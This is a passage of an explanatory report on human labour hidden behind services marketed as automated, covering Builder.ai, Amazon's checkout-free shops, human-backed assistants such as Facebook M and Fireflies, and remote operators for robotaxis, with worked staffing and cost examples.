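Later corrections were few and partial. BusinessCloud amended an article in October 2025 to include a denial from Duggal's lawyer, but kept the original claim. Mousicos's article on the technology site Tech.co carries no correction. Andrés's *Builder.ai Promised to Revolutionize Programming With AI* also presents the 700 programmers as fact.

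The claim has entered at least one reference database, the OECD's monitor of news about harm involving AI. The monitor's entry, *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities*, states that the company relied on human labour "instead of AI". The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. The articles listed below it include Chinese reports from September 2025 with headlines about 700 Indian programmers posing as AI. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views, but a researcher who used the entry to count cases of fake AI would be including a false story.

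An unrelated company, Builder.io, took some of the blame because of its similar name. Dexerto's *Builder.io in PR nightmare after AI rival exposed* quotes people urging the company to rebrand.

Former Builder.ai engineers feared for their careers and could not easily distance themselves from the company, because it was on their CVs. Three of them told Orosz that they had seen no warning signs before the collapse. One had trusted the leadership partly because Duggal had won an Ernst & Young entrepreneur award in 2024.

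Some headlines, including those in IBTimes UK and the accounting news site Going Concern, also used the ethnic joke that AI stands for "Actually Indians". The joke presents Indian programmers as the fraud, but the alleged fraud was in accounts they did not keep. It also leaves out the developers in other countries and the mostly British-based team behind the code generator.

### Investigations in the United States and India

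In the weeks before Builder.ai announced its insolvency, prosecutors at the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan demanded information that included customer lists and accounting policies (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025, *Builder.ai faced US probe before company collapsed, reports say*). A former employee told Combs that investigators were interested in inflated sales and round-tripping (*Subpoenas issued before Builder.ai declared insolvency*). The reported demands concern the company's finances, though false claims about AI can also break the law.

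In August 2025, FBI officers served a subpoena on Andres Elizondo, a former chief financial officer of Builder.ai, at an airport near Dallas. The subpoena cited possible wire fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy, according to Accounting Today's *Builder.ai ex-CFO subpoenaed for auditor communications*. A person familiar with Elizondo's situation said he was not a target and was cooperating voluntarily. Elizondo had left in 2023 and the company never found a replacement, so it had no permanent finance chief when it gave lenders the $220 million forecast.

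Prosecutors asked Elizondo for his communications with Duggal and with Paul Goldwin, a partner at the London accounting firm PKF Littlejohn. Goldwin had signed off the British company's accounts from 2020 to 2023. He had earlier been a director of SMX, a computer reseller that Duggal had run. PKF Littlejohn said that Goldwin did not know Duggal personally and that it had audited only the British company, not the American one under scrutiny. Its lawyer said they understood that neither the firm nor Goldwin was under investigation.

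Prosecutors had announced no charges by 20 October 2025, when Bloomberg published *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025). Laffaz knew of no charges in April 2026.

In a separate Indian case, the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, filed a criminal complaint against Duggal in New Delhi in April 2026. The complaint concerns his earlier cloud-computing business, Nivio, and Videocon, an electronics group that collapsed in 2018. The agency alleges that Videocon made interest-free loans to Nivio's Indian company from 2008. It says an overseas Videocon company put 3.79 million Swiss francs into Duggal's Swiss holding company at an inflated valuation in May 2011. It also alleges that another $3.7 million reached Duggal and the holding company through a chain of five overseas entities between 2011 and 2014.

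Duggal's representative called the charges "baseless" and expected the court to dismiss them. The Delhi High Court had cancelled an earlier arrest warrant against him in December 2024 on jurisdictional grounds. Laffaz explains that Duggal does not formally become an accused until the court accepts the complaint, although the headline of Crosby (2026), *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds*, describes him as "charged". The last alleged payment dates from 2014, two years before he founded Builder.ai.

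## How software passes tasks to hidden workers

Builder.ai's outside programmers could spend weeks on one customer's app. In many other products sold as automatic, software picks which tasks to send to a person, who spends seconds or minutes on each. This is called exception handling. A service that sends 5% of its tasks to people can look the same to customers as one that sends 70%, though the second needs 14 times as many workers for the same number of tasks.

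### How a task reaches a person

Suppose a shopper takes a yoghurt from a shelf in a shop without checkouts. Cameras film the shopper's hand, and a sensor in the shelf detects the drop in weight. A machine-learning model uses this data to infer that the shopper most likely took one strawberry yoghurt. It gives this answer a confidence score of 97%, which is its estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

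The company sets a confidence threshold in advance, such as 95%. If the model's score reaches it, the yoghurt goes straight onto the bill. If another shopper blocked the camera and the score is only 80%, the software puts the video clip in a queue. A worker in another country watches the clip and chooses an answer. The item then appears on the shop's bill with no sign that a person was involved. The company can also use the clip and the worker's answer to train the next version of the model to do better on similar cases.

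Dilip Kumar, who helped invent Amazon's Just Walk Out system, described much the same process in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He said that if the score falls below the threshold, "maybe somebody should verify it". Amazon's staff also review a sample of cases that came close to the threshold to learn what would have raised the model's confidence.

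This works only if the scores are accurate. A model is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it scores at 90% are right. An overconfident model may score a wrong answer at 99%, and that answer will never reach the queue. To find such mistakes, people have to check some of the high-scoring answers too, even when the queue is empty. Kumar said Amazon does this because the system "can't audit itself".

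Services that handle phone calls or taxis like Waymo's need people standing by, because a call or a taxi stopped in traffic can't wait in a queue for an hour as a bill can.

### Trading errors against labour

A higher threshold sends more tasks to people and lets fewer mistakes through. The table gives figures for an invented shop with 1,000 sales, 29 of which the model gets wrong. The figures leave out mistakes by the workers, who would probably make some.

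| Threshold | Sales sent to people | Wrong bills that still go out |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 29 |
| 80% | 30 | 17 |
| 95% | 100 | 8 |
| 99% | 300 | 2 |

The first 30 checks prevent 12 wrong bills, or one for every 2.5 checks. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% takes another 200 checks and prevents only six more wrong bills, or one for about every 33 checks.

Where the company should stop depends on what a check costs and what a mistake costs. If the model's confidence is *c*, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *c*. Checking pays when that chance, multiplied by the cost of a mistake, is more than the cost of the check. The cheapest threshold is therefore:

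threshold = 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of a mistake)

Say a wrong bill costs the shop $15 in refunds, staff time and lost business, and a check takes three minutes. If the worker earns $15 an hour, each check costs 75 cents and the best threshold is 95%. If the worker earns $3 an hour, each check costs 15 cents and the best threshold rises to 99%. If the shop moved the work to the cheaper place, it would triple its checks from 100 to 300 per 1,000 sales and still cut their total cost from $75 to $45.

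A company may send many tasks to people because their labour is cheap or because mistakes in its business are expensive, so a high human share does not always mean that the model is bad.

### How many workers, and what they cost

The number of people at work at any moment follows from a short formula:

workers busy = tasks per hour × human share × hours per task

A hypothetical service receives 6,000 tasks an hour, each of which would take a person three minutes. If people handle 70% of the tasks, they complete 4,200 an hour, which takes 210 workers. At 5%, they complete 300 an hour, which takes 15 workers.

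The service would need more employees than that, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 4.2 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. A service that ran day and night at the same pace would need about 880 employees at the higher human share and 63 at the lower. It would also need some extra workers, because tasks arrive in bursts and a team with no spare capacity never clears its backlog.

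Wages show why the queue so often ends up in a poorer country. These are the yearly costs for the same service, counting only the hours when workers are busy:

| Human share | Workers busy | Wages at $15 an hour | Wages at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 210 | $27.6 million | $5.5 million |
| 5% | 15 | $2.0 million | $0.4 million |

With a human share of 70%, the company saves $22 million a year by moving the work. It can do that as fast as it can hire and train people, whereas nobody can promise when a model will improve. If the workers earned $15 an hour, a model that cut the human share to 5% would save even more, nearly $26 million. But once the work has moved to people on $3 an hour, the same improvement saves only about $5 million, so replacing them is less urgent.

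A company can close the queue when checking even the answers with the lowest confidence scores costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. In the shop example, that happens once every answer is at least 95% likely to be right if workers earn $15 an hour, or 99% if they earn $3. The company would therefore keep a low-paid queue open longer than a better-paid one. It would still want a few people to audit the model, because it can give high confidence scores to wrong answers.

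### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon opened its first shop without checkouts to the public in Seattle in January 2018. Shoppers identified themselves at the entrance, took what they wanted, left, and received a receipt later. The claim that people in India did much of the work comes from a May 2023 article by Theo Wayt in The Information, which described the situation in mid-2022.

Wayt reported that 1,000 or more workers labelled video and double-checked some sales for Amazon's cashier-free stores, and that there were 700 reviews per 1,000 sales. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, Amazon had been aiming for 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales and had not improved the system as fast as it expected.

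Few people noticed at the time. In April 2024 Amazon said it would remove the system from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods grocery shops in the United States, and media around the world repeated the year-old figures. Many articles said that workers in India had been watching shoppers through the cameras and adding up their bills. Wayt complained in The Information's *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that online media had distorted his story in spreading it. The Builder.ai story changed in much the same way a year later.

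Seven hundred reviews per 1,000 sales does not mean that the human share was 70%. Wayt told KUOW, in *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI*, that a review could concern someone who picked up an item and put it back. One shopper with a full basket might cause several reviews while ten others cause none. If a worker labelled a video after the customer had received the bill, that review trained the model but did not affect the sale, so it should not count towards the human share.

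Amazon's reply rests mainly on this last point. In a blog post on 17 April, Amazon (2024) denied that the system "relies on human reviewers watching from afar". It said that staff label real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the models but "don’t watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", and that computer vision generates the receipts automatically.

Kumar conceded more in his interview with Del Rey, published the same day. He said that people check "a very small percentage" of sales as part of producing the receipt, and that Amazon does not share the number. He also said that staff labelled a significant portion of the transactions when Amazon was first fitting the system into large shops, though not while the receipt was being produced. Asked about 700 in 1,000, he said "that sounds high" but did not give another figure.

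The blog post and the interview can both be accurate, since checking a recording is not watching live video. But someone who read only the post would probably conclude that nobody checked individual sales before billing, and Kumar said that people sometimes did. KUOW reported that customers often received receipts hours after leaving because a reviewer was going over the footage. Such delays would be strange if nearly every bill were automatic, though the report doesn't include the number of late receipts and may describe the early years.

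Amazon's workers in India most likely did both jobs, as Wayt originally reported, and spent a large part of their time on labelling. Nobody outside the company knows how they divided their time. There is no good evidence for the headline claim that they rang up each sale by video. But Amazon overstated its case when it called the reports simply erroneous, because it had acknowledged to Wayt that its staff validated some transactions.

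A rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales would still have mattered to the business, whatever the reviews were for. Suppose a review and a cashier's sale each took a minute. A thousand sales would then take a cashier almost 17 hours, and 700 reviews would take nearly 12. Amazon would have removed the checkout but kept about 70% of the labour time, at lower wages and with cameras to pay for. At the target of 20 to 50 reviews, the labour would take less than an hour.

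Amazon gave other reasons for taking the system out of its big grocery shops. It said people doing a large weekly shop wanted to see their spending as they went, which Just Walk Out could not show them. Kumar also told GeekWire that covering a large shop with cameras and sensors cost a lot. Amazon replaced the system with "Dash" carts, on which customers scan their own items and see a running total. The cost of a cart system depends on the number of shoppers rather than the floor area. Customers also do part of the cashier's job, as Taylor said of the McDonald's kiosks. These reasons are believable, but the reviews could also have been a cost.

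According to Consumer Goods Technology, Jon Jenkins, a senior executive on the Just Walk Out team, said that a new type of shop can need more human help, but that AI does almost all the work in small shops with identical shelf layouts. Familiar shelves produce high confidence scores, which keep the queue for human review short. Amazon has since replaced the model. The old model determined the shopper's location, the item taken and the quantity in sequence. The new one analyses all the sensor data at once, and Amazon says it works better when cameras are blocked or products are unfamiliar.

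Amazon closed nearly all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops on 1 February 2026, keeping those in California open longer to meet state rules, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*. The company said it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding them, but it still sells the technology to others. In an announcement updated in May 2026, Amazon said the system was used in more than 360 outside locations in five countries, up from about 140 in April 2024, and in break rooms at more than 40 of its own North American warehouses. With it, one hospital cafeteria cut its queue from 25 minutes to three. New sites were still opening in September 2026, including a shop at a technical college in Washington state, VendingMarketWatch reported.

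Kumar told GeekWire in 2024 that Amazon could open so many shops at once only because human involvement had gone down. The growth since then is indirect evidence for his account, since few companies would expand a system that needed 700 reviews per 1,000 sales. Amazon has still not published the share of sales that people review, and a stadium that buys the system cannot work it out for itself.

### Assistants with people behind them

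An assistant that takes requests in ordinary language may be asked for anything, so a much larger share of its cases will be exceptions than with a shop's model, which only has to recognise the goods on its shelves. In the mid-2010s, several companies sold or tested such assistants before software could do the job alone.

Facebook launched M inside its Messenger app in August 2015. People used it to book restaurants, buy flowers, argue with cable companies and request drawings. The software suggested a reply to each message, and a contractor reviewed it, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. The contractor sent the reply if it made sense and wrote a better one if it did not. The system learned from both the approvals and the corrections.

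On this description, M's human share was 100%, like Julie Desk's. Big Medium, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes something closer to exception handling, in which a person invisibly took over when the algorithms could not work out what the user wanted. M may have worked differently at different times or for different requests. Facebook would not say how many people it employed on the project.

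When the head of Messenger, David Marcus, announced M, he called it "artificial intelligence that's trained and supervised by people" (quoted in Fortune, 2015). "Supervised" understates the role of workers who wrote answers and drew pictures, and users could not tell which messages came from a person. But anyone who read the announcement knew that people might see their requests, so Facebook was more open about M than most companies were about the other products described here.

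Facebook hoped that the contractors would train software to replace them. They recorded both their reply to each request and the steps they took to fulfil it, according to Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs*. Leek (2016) noted in *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?* that Facebook first estimated this would take tens of thousands of examples, but the eventual answer was millions or more.

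M never got beyond about 2,000 users in California, and Facebook closed it on 19 January 2018. The staffing formula shows why it could not grow much further. If a million people each made one three-minute request a day, and a person handled every one, about 2,100 workers would be needed at any given moment. In April 2017 Facebook had given the general public a much simpler feature that ran without contractors and suggested things like stickers and polls during conversations. It once misread two friends' discussion of a novel about corpses drained of blood and suggested dinner plans, according to CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018).

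Facebook offered M's contractors other work at a time when it was adding 4,000 content moderators to the 3,500 it already had. Some of the contractors may have moved from M to content moderation, another service that looked automatic but relied on people.

The New York start-up x.ai, which has no connection with Elon Musk's company xAI, chose the narrower task of arranging meetings by e-mail. It called its assistant Amy or Andrew Ingram, to give it the initials A.I., and advertised it as artificial intelligence. Bloomberg reported in April 2016 that workers known as AI trainers, some of them working 12 hours a day, were checking how the software had interpreted the messages. Customers' business contacts had not signed up for the service, so they had even less reason than the customers to think that a stranger might read their e-mails.

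Google Duplex, a restaurant-booking assistant, shows how much the human share depends on what the company counts. Google told the New York Times in May 2019 that a person placed about 25% of the calls. A person stepped in later in about 15% of the calls that the software began, or about 11% of all calls. People were therefore involved in about 36% of calls, so the automation rate was about 64%, rather than the 75% implied by the first figure alone.

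Google's engineers disclosed in a May 2018 blog post that Duplex could recognise a call it could not complete and pass it to a human operator, but diners booking a table had little reason to read an engineering blog.

Fireflies, a company that sells automatic meeting notes, began with no software to pass tasks to workers, so its founders took the notes themselves. In November 2025 co-founder Sam Udotong wrote on LinkedIn that in 2017 the company had charged $100 a month "for an AI that was really just two guys". He and his co-founder, Krish Ramineni, dialled into customers' meetings under the name Fred, silently took notes, and sent them 10 minutes after the meeting ended. *Fireflies’ founder Sam Udotong admits early ‘AI’ transcription was done manually* (Ngo, 2025) reports that they did this for about 100 meetings and that the income paid the $750 monthly rent on their San Francisco flat.

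This was impersonation, with humans doing all of the work. Udotong wrote, "We told our customers there's an 'AI that'll join a meeting'." After other LinkedIn users criticised him, he added that early business customers had known there was a "human in the loop" and had not minded. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the founders told some customers and not others. "Human in the loop" also usually means that a person supervises or corrects a machine, but the founders had no machine to supervise at that point.

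Udotong is the only source for this story. He told it as a story of hardship before Fireflies reached a $1 billion valuation in 2025, so he may have embellished the details over the years. But he had no obvious reason to falsely claim that he had deceived his own customers. The company says it has since automated the note-taking. By 2020 MIT News was describing Fred as an AI assistant that joined calls and transcribed them.

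### Why companies do this, and why the work often stays

Doing the task by hand is a cheap way to find out whether anyone wants it done. Wilkins reports in *Founder Admits His "AI Transcription" Startup Was Just Him Joining People's Meetings* that the Fireflies founders would have needed months to build meeting transcription software in 2017, and had already failed with six other ventures. Taking notes themselves required only their time. Facebook gave a similar reason for M when it closed the service, saying it had wanted to learn what people "needed and expected of an assistant".

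The work also produces data that a company cannot easily buy. M's contractors showed which requests people actually made and how to fulfil them. A start-up without customers has no such records, and without them it may not be able to build the product that would attract customers. Human workers can provide the service while the start-up collects these records.

Companies also have a less respectable reason for keeping quiet about these workers. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told KUOW that concealing human labour can raise a company's valuation by persuading investors that it has powerful AI and low running costs. Suppose the invented service with 6,000 tasks an hour charges 60 cents per task and pays its workers $15 an hour. With a human share of 70%, wages average 52.5 cents per task, leaving 7.5 cents. With a human share of 5%, wages average less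 than 4 cents, leaving about 56. Investors who value the company by what it keeps from each sale, and who believe the human share is 5% when it is 70%, would pay more than seven times what they should. American authorities have brought cases over concealed human work at the shopping app Nate and at Presto, which sells drive-through ordering systems.

Keeping workers secret also makes it easier for companies to pay them the lowest possible wages, Shestakofsky said. That is plausible but hard to test, because wages in the places where companies send this work are low for other reasons too.

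Founders usually describe the human work as temporary, and sometimes it is. Fireflies appears to have replaced its founders with software within a few years, helped by rapid industry-wide progress in speech recognition. M came a few years too early for large language models, which can handle many of the requests that its software could not.

In other products the queue gets shorter but does not disappear, partly because the tasks keep changing. When a shop moves its shelves or starts selling a new brand of yoghurt, the model's confidence drops again. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to the layout and products of Amazon Fresh shops would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. People would have had to label at least some of the new footage, though Amazon also uses computer-generated examples.

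Growth has a similar effect. If the invented service cut its human share from 70% to 5% but took on 14 times as many tasks, it would still need 210 workers, even though the company could truthfully say that its automation rate had risen from 30% to 95%. Kumar similarly said that needing less human help per sale allowed Amazon to open more shops. We can't tell from that remark whether the number of workers in India went up or down.

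Rare requests are the hardest to automate. A company can gather thousands of examples of people booking a table for two, but not of people sending parrots to journalists. Each unusual request may come up only once, but together they can make up a large part of the work. A company can refuse them, which is roughly what Facebook did when it replaced M with stickers and polls. Otherwise it has to keep paying people until a model can handle requests unlike those it was trained on.

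### The case for starting by hand, and the question of consent

In his LinkedIn post, reported by Ngo, Udotong argued that founders can best test an idea by doing the product's job themselves. This approach has considerable merit, because a founder who sits through 100 meetings learns which notes people read and which they ignore. If nobody wants the service, the founder has lost a few weeks rather than an investor's millions. The early customers also received the notes they paid for, and in 2017 a person's notes were probably better than a program's. Some of Udotong's defenders on LinkedIn saw the episode simply as determination.

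His critics objected to the lack of consent. Umar Aftab, who works in automation, wrote that customers "wanted a bot in the meeting, not an uninvited person". People in a meeting may discuss a colleague's illness or a planned takeover, and they might speak differently if they knew a stranger was listening. The customer who hired Fred had at least agreed to let something record the conversation, but the other people on the call may only have seen a name on the list of participants.

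This objection holds even if the notes were good, because the customers were also choosing who would hear what they said. The claim that the early business customers did not mind is also a weak defence, because if they knew, the founders could have told everyone else too.

If customers would behave differently on learning that people do the work, then that fact matters to them, even if founders could argue that telling them spoils the test. Researchers who use the Wizard of Oz method hide the experimenter for the same reason, but they tell participants soon afterwards, whereas Fireflies' customers read about it on LinkedIn eight years later.

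Most of the benefits do not depend on secrecy. M's users knew that people supervised the service, and Facebook still learned what users wanted and collected its training data. Two founders could offer meeting notes at $100 a month, "written by us for now and by software later", and find out whether people would pay. They would lose the customers who wanted only a machine, but those customers have the strongest objection to being misled.

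A service run by hand can mislead its founders too. They may learn that people will pay $100 a month for notes taken by an attentive person, but not how much people would pay for an early program that makes mistakes. Facebook learned from M that people enjoyed an assistant that could do almost anything, but then found that it could not build such an assistant in software.

Investors need to know different things than customers do. An investor may be happy to back two people taking notes by hand, provided they say so, because the investor is then betting that software will take over the work. If the founders present the software as finished, the investor pays for something that does not exist yet. The reports of Udotong's post describe what he told customers but not what he told investors in 2017, so there are no grounds for saying that Fireflies deceived its investors.

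## Remote operators behind self-driving cars and robots

When a driverless taxi cannot find a way past a blocked lane, it can request help from a person in an office, possibly in another country. The taxi may be standing in traffic with a passenger inside, so the answer has to come within seconds. At most robotaxi companies that person can only advise the software, but at Tesla they can also drive the car remotely.

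In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote operators. Their replies are unusually detailed, but the information is self-reported, and each company withheld some of the most useful numbers.

### From the request to the answer

Aurora, whose driverless trucks use only remote assistance, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. According to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, remote staff might explain an unusual road closure, and the truck follows their suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so.

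Motional's reply to Markey describes how its remote assistance works. For example, if one of its cars cannot interpret temporary traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a request to an office in Las Vegas, along with a plan for getting out. A worker there sees the surroundings through the car's outside cameras and sensors, but cannot see or hear the passengers. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row. The software then checks the road again, and the car moves only if the way is clear. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send someone to the car.

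Remote assistance and teleoperation differ in who is in control at each moment:

| Moment | Remote assistance | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| The person looks at the scene | Software drives, or has stopped the car | Software has usually stopped the car |
| The person acts | Software accepts or rejects the advice | The person drives |
| The connection fails | Software keeps driving or pulls over | The car loses its driver and must stop itself |

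Delay also matters much more in teleoperation. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American offices and 250 to those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels almost three metres in 250 milliseconds. Someone steering it remotely would see each obstacle late, and their correction would also take time to reach the car. An extra tenth of a second matters little to a worker who spends several seconds studying a road closure.

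The worker's thinking time is the longer delay, and the road can change in the meantime. Waymo has published a video in which one of its cars holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

### Waymo's 70 people

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They supported 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 workers on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 employees.

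About half of these workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half are in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed the Philippine operation at a Senate hearing on 4 February, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo oversees the Philippine staff through outside vendors, so it appears to have both outsourced and offshored the work.

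Workers answer requests that range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They must pass a test for each type of request before answering it. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing.

That team also has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A worker can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). By November, Waymo's cars were banned from California freeways, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

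The newsletter Understanding AI, quoted by Human Progress, called 70 a "surprisingly small number" for such a fleet. Another Human Progress post argues from this number that the vehicles are not "just remote-controlled cars" and that the software handles the vast majority of situations without human help.

The first conclusion is right. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles driven every hour. If the cars average 20 mph, about 1,200 of them are moving at any moment, which is too many for 70 people to steer.

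The second does not follow from the staffing figure. If each request took a worker 30 seconds, 70 busy workers could answer 8,400 an hour, which is one for every three miles, or more than three per ride. Workers also wait for requests, so the true figure may be far lower, but a small staff can help very often if each answer is short.

Waymo and the other six companies would not tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo argued that the number of requests would mislead people, because its software resolves the vast majority before a worker replies. Publishing the number of requests that workers answer would avoid that problem. Waymo also said that requests per mile had fallen "materially" and that disclosing the figures would help competitors.

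Motional gave a partial figure, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Its software has evidently got better at going around them, but this share can fall even if the total number of interactions rises.

Waymo's February figures are probably out of date. By August the company was deploying cars in 15 American cities, where they kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

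### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave figures only under pressure. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The New York Times then reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

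Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and the company said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. A car can request help every few miles and still drive without it 96% of the time. With so few remote assistants, most of the 1.5 workers per vehicle must have been doing other jobs.

If each request takes 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 workers could help its fleet about as often as Cruise's staff helped Cruise's fleet. Waymo's software may well need much less help than Cruise's did, but the size of Waymo's staff does not prove it.

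General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. In its reply to Markey, Tesla said that its remote operators can give advice, change a car's path, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they can drive the car, but they must take over while it is stationary, and the software limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. All the operators are Tesla employees in Austin or Palo Alto, but Tesla did not say how many it has.

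Remote operators had crashed Tesla robotaxis five times by October 2026, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026). In July 2025 an operator in Austin drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. The public learned of both only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports. That same month a remotely driven car hit a tree stump in Houston. In August remotely driven cars touched a parked SUV in Dallas at 0.4 mph and hit a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph. No passengers were on board in the four Austin and Dallas crashes.

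Tesla's crash reports leave out remote takeovers that went well, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from Lambert's observation that every takeover in them ended in a collision. Operators might have moved cars safely thousands of times or only a few. The reports do show that a low speed limit reduces the damage without preventing the crashes.

The crashes of July 2025 and January 2026 also cast doubt on Tesla's description of its service. In March 2026 the company told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but in both crashes a safety monitor in the car had asked for remote help (Electrek, 2026). The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). That October, federal regulators put the Tesla robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles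 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

### When is a car driverless?

If a car's software cannot determine whether a road is closed and a remote worker answers the question, the car still steers, brakes and detects pedestrians itself. Calling the car driverless is reasonable, although a person has made a judgement that a driver would normally make.

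When a remote worker draws a path around a parked lorry, the worker decides where the car should go, but the car still chooses its speed, waits for cyclists and can reject the path. It is fair to call such a car "driverless", but false to say it needs no human help. When an operator remotely steers a Tesla down an alley, however, the operator is the car's driver.

A useful test of how much a car depends on its remote operator is what happens when the connection drops. A car that was waiting for an answer or a path may get stuck and block the road, but it can still drive itself to a safe place, while a car that someone was steering remotely no longer has a driver.

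The companies similarly argue that driving means controlling the vehicle and responding to the road in real time, and that their remote workers do neither. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. An industry consortium wrote those guidelines, and Aurora says it led the effort to define "remote assistance".

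Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, thinks the line is less clear. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a single input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car requesting help may drop for a few tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, in which it needs no human driver, to Level 2, in which a human must supervise it. He also complains that Waymo dodged the question at the Senate hearing. Waymo has since told Markey in writing, "We do not utilize remote drivers."

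Level 2 poorly describes what Waymo's workers do, because they don't watch the road continuously and have no brake. But Koopman is right that a person can affect safety without touching the controls. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which cites federal crash investigators.

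Software that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation. This is a serious problem for the companies' claim that their software rejects dangerous advice. A wrong one-word answer can be more dangerous than a badly drawn path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the path.

### Foreign staff and driving licences

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. Its workers in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office argues that a Philippine licence is no substitute because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that these workers learn American road rules, retrain every six months and never drive the cars.

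Markey has the better argument, at least for questions about what a sign or signal means. Someone who grew up around American school buses will probably be quicker to recognise that one is unloading children than someone who learned about them in a course. But his office did not establish where the worker in the school-bus incident was or what licence they held, so that case is not evidence against using foreign staff.

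Markey's argument about distance is weaker. His office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The delay to Waymo's foreign offices is 250 milliseconds, while information from Motional's cars takes 300 milliseconds to reach its staff, who are all in the United States.

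Critics also worry about national security. In February 2026, Representative Buddy Carter asked the transport secretary to investigate foreign "remote vehicle operators" (Carter, 2026). A hostile government or criminal could try to pressure workers abroad or break into their accounts. The potential damage depends on which remote commands the vehicle accepts. Aurora notes that its trucks take no remote commands to steer, brake or accelerate, so an intruder could not drive them. A system that allows remote driving carries a greater risk, even if all its staff are in Texas.

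Tesla requires its operators to have held an American licence for at least three years, but they still hit a fence, a barricade, a tree stump, an SUV and a dumpster. A licence shows that someone can drive from inside a car, which doesn't mean they can judge distances through cameras.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings on 31 March 2026. Federal regulators do require companies to report crashes, and the form has an entry for cases where a remote operator was driving. Tesla first used that entry for the Houston crash.

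California went further on 28 April with its biggest change to self-driving rules since 2018, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state now distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, who do not drive the vehicle. Both must meet training standards. The original proposal required a special permit for both, but under the final version only remote drivers need one and assistants need a valid driving licence instead, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

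California also required each car to have a two-way voice link to a remote human operator by 1 July 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Companies must report new kinds of data, including system failures and immobilised vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Records of immobilised cars should show some of the cases where remote help failed or came too late.

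China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but has since loosened the rule. Such a ratio ensures that an operator is available, but it also forces companies to keep paying operators after better software has made them unnecessary.

### Robots in the home and on stage

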